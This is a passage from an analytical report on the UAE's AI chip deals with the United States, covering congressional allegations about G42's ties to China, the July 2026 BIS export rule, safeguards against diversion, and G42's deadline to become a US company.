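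But each official also told his listeners roughly what they wanted to hear. In Beijing, Sheikh Mohamed called China a "long-term and reliable strategic partner", according to Xinhua, and phrases like "digital economy" are broad enough that a Chinese official could take them to include AI. In April 2026 the crown prince of Abu Dhabi told Xi that the UAE was ready to "deepen cooperation in various fields", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets With Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed* (2026). Alsuwaidi was in the crown prince's delegation, and China's premier told the crown prince that China would welcome more Emirati investment in AI, Gulf Today (2026) reported. Al Otaiba's "We are not hedging" came less than four weeks later. The ambassador did not mention China's invitation to his audience in Washington, though the invitation does not show that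 the UAE agreed to invest more.

Emirati officials have also praised Chinese AI. Faisal Al Bannai, who led the development of the UAE's Falcon models, called DeepSeek's success "fantastic news" and planned new models inspired by it, according to AFP (2025). In early 2026, an expert told the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, that the UAE "wonders if they can get the best of both worlds". The think tank listed American chips and Chinese computing power among the things the country hoped to combine. If the UAE bought a lot of Chinese computing power for AI, the single-policy explanation would be wrong.

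The known chip purchases so far, nearly all of them American, support that position. The policy is much less clear on investing in Chinese AI companies and using open Chinese models. Officials have emphasized different things on these questions, which leaves the UAE room to pursue such investments and models or avoid them.

Emirati speakers also differ on how free the choice was. Al Otaiba presented it as the UAE's own, saying "We made a choice." Al Olama said that the Americans tell countries to choose. Obaid AlZaabi, a political analyst not speaking for the government, said in September 2026 that the UAE "had to pick" because the United States had made exclusivity a condition of taking part in AI (i24NEWS's *UAE bets on US AI as Gulf emerges as battleground* (2026)). These accounts are compatible, because the UAE could have refused, as it did over the F-35, but would probably have gone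 without the chips.

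## What members of Congress alleged, and the conditions now set on G42's chips

Weeks after G42 said it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers, Mike Gallagher, chairman of the House China committee, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting the company on the Entity List. Organisations on the list need special permission to receive American technology, so a listing could have cut G42 off from Microsoft and Nvidia.

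### The letters of 2024

Gallagher wrote to Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, on 3 January 2024, alleging that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies, and still had active relationships with Huawei and the genetics company BGI (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024). He feared that Huawei could use G42 to get hardware and cloud computing that American export controls denied it. He also thought G42's computing power could help BGI analyse data it had collected from Americans. BIS had put BGI subsidiaries on the Entity List in March 2023.

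He also described a network of Emirati and Chinese companies around Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive. Xiao had held senior posts at Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati spyware developer DarkMatter. Gallagher cited a Wire China article reporting that Pegasus had opened a branch in Beijing with Xiao as its executive director.

Gallagher was also worried about G42's and Xiao's research ties. Xiao held a leadership position at MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi AI university, which had ties to Chinese universities subject to American export controls. In June 2023, G42 signed a research agreement with Petuum, an American AI company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University and had early investment from China's Tencent. Gallagher asked BIS to investigate whether G42 and Xiao were using these ties to transfer technology illegally.

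The letter is better evidence of connections than of transfers. Gallagher wrote that American hardware and software were at "significant risk for diversion", which is a prediction. He also relied partly on the New York Times report of November 2023, so his letter does not independently confirm that report. The committee's public summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), overstates his claim about a scientist with links to G42. It accuses the man of stealing American military-funded research, but Gallagher wrote only that he did such research while enrolled in a Chinese talent programme.

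Gallagher asked Commerce to examine G42 and 13 named subsidiaries and affiliates, including Presight and a G42 investment company in Shanghai. He wanted an explanation by 2 February for any that the department decided not to list. Commerce does not appear to have published a reply, and in 2026 it approved G42 by name to buy advanced chips.

In its statement eight days after the letter, G42 "categorically" denied the allegations and called any suggestion that it had broken the law "unfounded and irresponsible". It did not respond to each of Gallagher's claims individually.

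Microsoft's investment in G42 that April did not satisfy House Republicans. In July 2024 John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor, and Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked the Biden administration for a classified briefing and an intelligence assessment of G42's ties to China, but no such assessment is public.

### The missile report

The most specific allegation against G42 came from the Financial Times on 25 October 2025. According to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, which summarises the report, American intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had provided Huawei with technology that then helped China extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight. American officials believed the improvement would give Chinese fighter pilots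 more time to target American aircraft in a war over Taiwan.

The Financial Times reported that it was unclear whether G42 knew that China's military would use the technology. Officials who learned of the transfer debated how it should affect cooperation with the UAE, which may not have broken any law. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, called G42's involvement "unconfirmed" in *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), but also urged the Trump administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE.

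In January 2024, G42 had already denied any connection to China's "military industrial complex". The intelligence dates from 2022, the year G42 says it began to turn away from Chinese companies. If the report is right, either the transfer came before that turn or G42 did not keep to it.

Some critics have claimed more than the evidence supports. *American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 report from Senate Banking Democrats written by Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff, says that officials reportedly caught G42 providing "U.S. technology" for China's missiles. Neither Middle East Eye nor FDD describes the technology as American. The distinction matters because American export law would not necessarily cover software that G42 had developed itself.

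### From the May 2025 framework to the first chips

By then the Trump administration had promised the UAE far more chips than G42 had ever received. During Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments agreed a framework for technology cooperation and announced a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The original agreement was for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, Middle East Eye reported. American companies would manage 400,000 of them in the UAE, and G42 would receive 100,000.

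In return, the UAE promised to match its investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. It also committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion and ensure controlled access to technology", according to a White House statement quoted by The Cipher Brief. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, spoke of "strong security guarantees" in The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025). These are officials' descriptions of the terms, and in August 2026 House Democrats were still asking Lutnick for the text of any agreements with the UAE on export controls and diversion.

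US officials spent part of 2025 weighing whether to sell chips directly to G42, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Middle East Eye. The first licence, issued that October, included no chips for G42. On 19 November the Commerce Department authorised the company to buy 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, about a third of its planned yearly share. The approval carried "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

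G42 has responded to such requirements with what it calls the Regulated Technology Environment, a system of physical security, cybersecurity and audits for controlled American technology. It is unclear who audits the system, or whether the auditor reports to G42, the American government or both. An audit that G42 commissions and keeps private would reassure outsiders much less than one that BIS can read.

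G42 accepted more direct American scrutiny in February 2026. At a congressional hearing, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, described a monitoring system that G42 had promised to set up, according to TNW. The system, which he called a "common operating picture", is meant to show American officials whether anyone is using G42's chips in the UAE in breach of export rules. G42 also announced an "Assurance Compute Framework" for American chips that month. Warren's staff objected that G42, which owns the framework, could set standards to suit itself because it wants to buy more chips.

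Xiao said in January that the first deliveries would power the initial 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster on the campus. Only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42 by July, according to Just Security.

### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026, BIS took the UAE off its missile technology list, which had made the country subject to the 2023 licence requirement. It also moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, alongside NATO members and other close allies.

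This would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, because BIS no longer enforces it for most countries outside its restricted groups. But BIS made an exception for the UAE. According to the Federal Register, advanced chips going there still need a licence unless the final recipient and every end user are approved entities.

BIS approved the UAE's government agencies, including its armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors. It also approved G42, Core42 and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, still needs licences, although BIS "intends to favorably review" its applications.

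G42 and Core42 have weaker rights than the government agencies and the American companies, which can also use an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization to receive certain other sensitive goods without individual licences. G42 and Core42 can't use it, and only their approval has an end date, 6 April 2027.

Any other company in the UAE can ask BIS for approval. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives the Defense and Energy Departments no part in these decisions. Warren and the House Democrats have asked whether those departments had a say in the UAE's upgrade.

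### Diversion, remote access and know-how

The rule deals best with physical diversion of chips. Exporters must know who will receive and use the chips, and BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE to monitor trade in sensitive goods. Approval does not override BIS's separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users, so a shipment to a company headquartered in China would still need a licence, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). Some members of Congress also want technical protection. Warren and the Republican senator Tom Cotton have introduced a Chip Security Act, which would direct Commerce to require security mechanisms for advanced chips.

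Remote access is harder to control because a customer in China could use chips that never leave Abu Dhabi. The main safeguards are checks on customers and the monitoring that Helberg described. Earlier licences also limited Chinese remote access, but Just Security argues that these limits ended when G42 no longer needed licences. The rule does not mention G42's monitoring system or make approval depend on it.

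Covington explains that exporters still need a licence if they know the chips will train AI models for Chinese companies for military-intelligence purposes or weapons of mass destruction. This rule covers the most dangerous uses, but only when the exporter knows about them, and ordinary commercial work for a Chinese customer seems to fall outside it. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that G42's licences had been contentious partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told her that the new system left no room for that debate within the administration.

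Controls on chips do very little to stop the transfer of know-how, which includes software, research and the skills of engineers. In the missile case, G42 allegedly passed on software, so neither counting chips nor checking who used them would have exposed the transfer. The relevant safeguards are G42's separation from Chinese partners and its security agreement with Microsoft. A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, also need protection against theft. Just Security warns that the American government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf to protect them.

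### The administration's reasons and Warren's objections

In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the upgrade by citing the UAE's status as a "Major Defense Partner" and its commitment to preventing the diversion of American technology. It also cited the UAE's support for American interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. In the rule itself, BIS adds that the UAE is America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and has invested over $1 trillion in the United States.

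Most of these are reasons to reward an ally, but they are weaker evidence that a particular company will keep chips away from China. The rule's explanation does not discuss Huawei or G42's Chinese ties. But Helberg said at the February hearing that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough due diligence, G42 had severed its ties with China. Nobody has published the findings of that due diligence.

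Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected on the day of the announcement. She cited "reported concerns about the diversion of sensitive technology to China" and called for Lutnick to testify (Senate Banking Committee, *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips*, 2026). She gave more detail in a letter to Lutnick on 5 August (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). In it, she cited a Politico report that the administration had overruled career staff who warned that the technology could reach China. She also cited a Wall Street Journal report that intercepted communications showed China aiming to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology. The reported communications are evidence of China's intentions, but G42 could have been a target without being a willing partner.

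Her point about the country group is easier to check. The UAE is the only member of A:5 outside the multilateral export control regimes, in which countries coordinate their restrictions on sensitive goods, and Freifeld reported the same. BIS responds that the UAE has its own trade controls and works closely with American officials. House Democrats Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks were not persuaded. In a letter of 19 August (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026), they asked what changes in the UAE's conduct, including towards China, had led Commerce to its decision. They requested a reply by 2 September, but none appears to be public.

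Warren also believes money influenced the decision. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. About $187 million went to Trump family entities up front, according to the report by Warren's staff. Xiao and G42's general counsel then joined World Liberty's board. The Wall Street Journal revealed the stake a year later.

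The White House denies any conflict of interest, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the defence that Trump's assets "are in a trust managed by his children". Helberg also denied that the UAE had obtained chips it could not otherwise have had, saying the United States wants to export them.

The timing fits Warren's suspicion, because Tahnoon had sought advanced chips for years and got them only after the investment. But the administration also left G42 out of the first licence and then approved far fewer chips than G42 wanted, which counts against the idea that the investment was a bribe. The Iran war could also explain the 2026 decision. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that Emirati officials approached the White House directly after the war started. No official body has found misconduct. The stake is a serious conflict of interest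 even if it didn't affect any decision, because outsiders can't tell whether the administration judged G42's security on its merits.

### Becoming a "U.S. company"

G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their approval. The rule does not define the phrase, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out, and BIS does not appear to have explained it elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026) takes it to mean companies headquartered in the United States. It could also mean companies registered under American law or mostly owned by Americans.

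The choice of definition could decide who controls G42. Tahnoon might keep control if the company only had to register in the United States or move its head office there, but he would probably have to give it up if Americans had to own a majority. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Emirati officials have indicated that American investors would own most of G42. The rule does not mention this promise.

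The rule's introduction ties the expiry deadline to G42 becoming an American company, but the binding text says only that the approval expires on 6 April 2027 "absent subsequent notice by BIS". On a literal reading, G42 could become an American company and still need BIS to act, or BIS could extend the approval without any change of ownership. This gives the American government considerable discretion, and G42 a reason to keep it satisfied until the approval expires.

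On 4 September 2026, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW. The options included bringing in an American majority shareholder or setting up a new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment on confidential discussions. Bloomberg had reported separate talks on 2 September about raising billions of dollars from outside investors, and both plans were at an early stage, according to *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital* (Valecha, 2026).

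No later report of a deal has appeared. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own shares in G42, but BIS did not consider those minority stakes enough to make G42 an American company. A majority sale would give the American government more oversight, but it would require Abu Dhabi to sell control of its leading AI company. G42 has until April to find a buyer or persuade BIS to accept something less.
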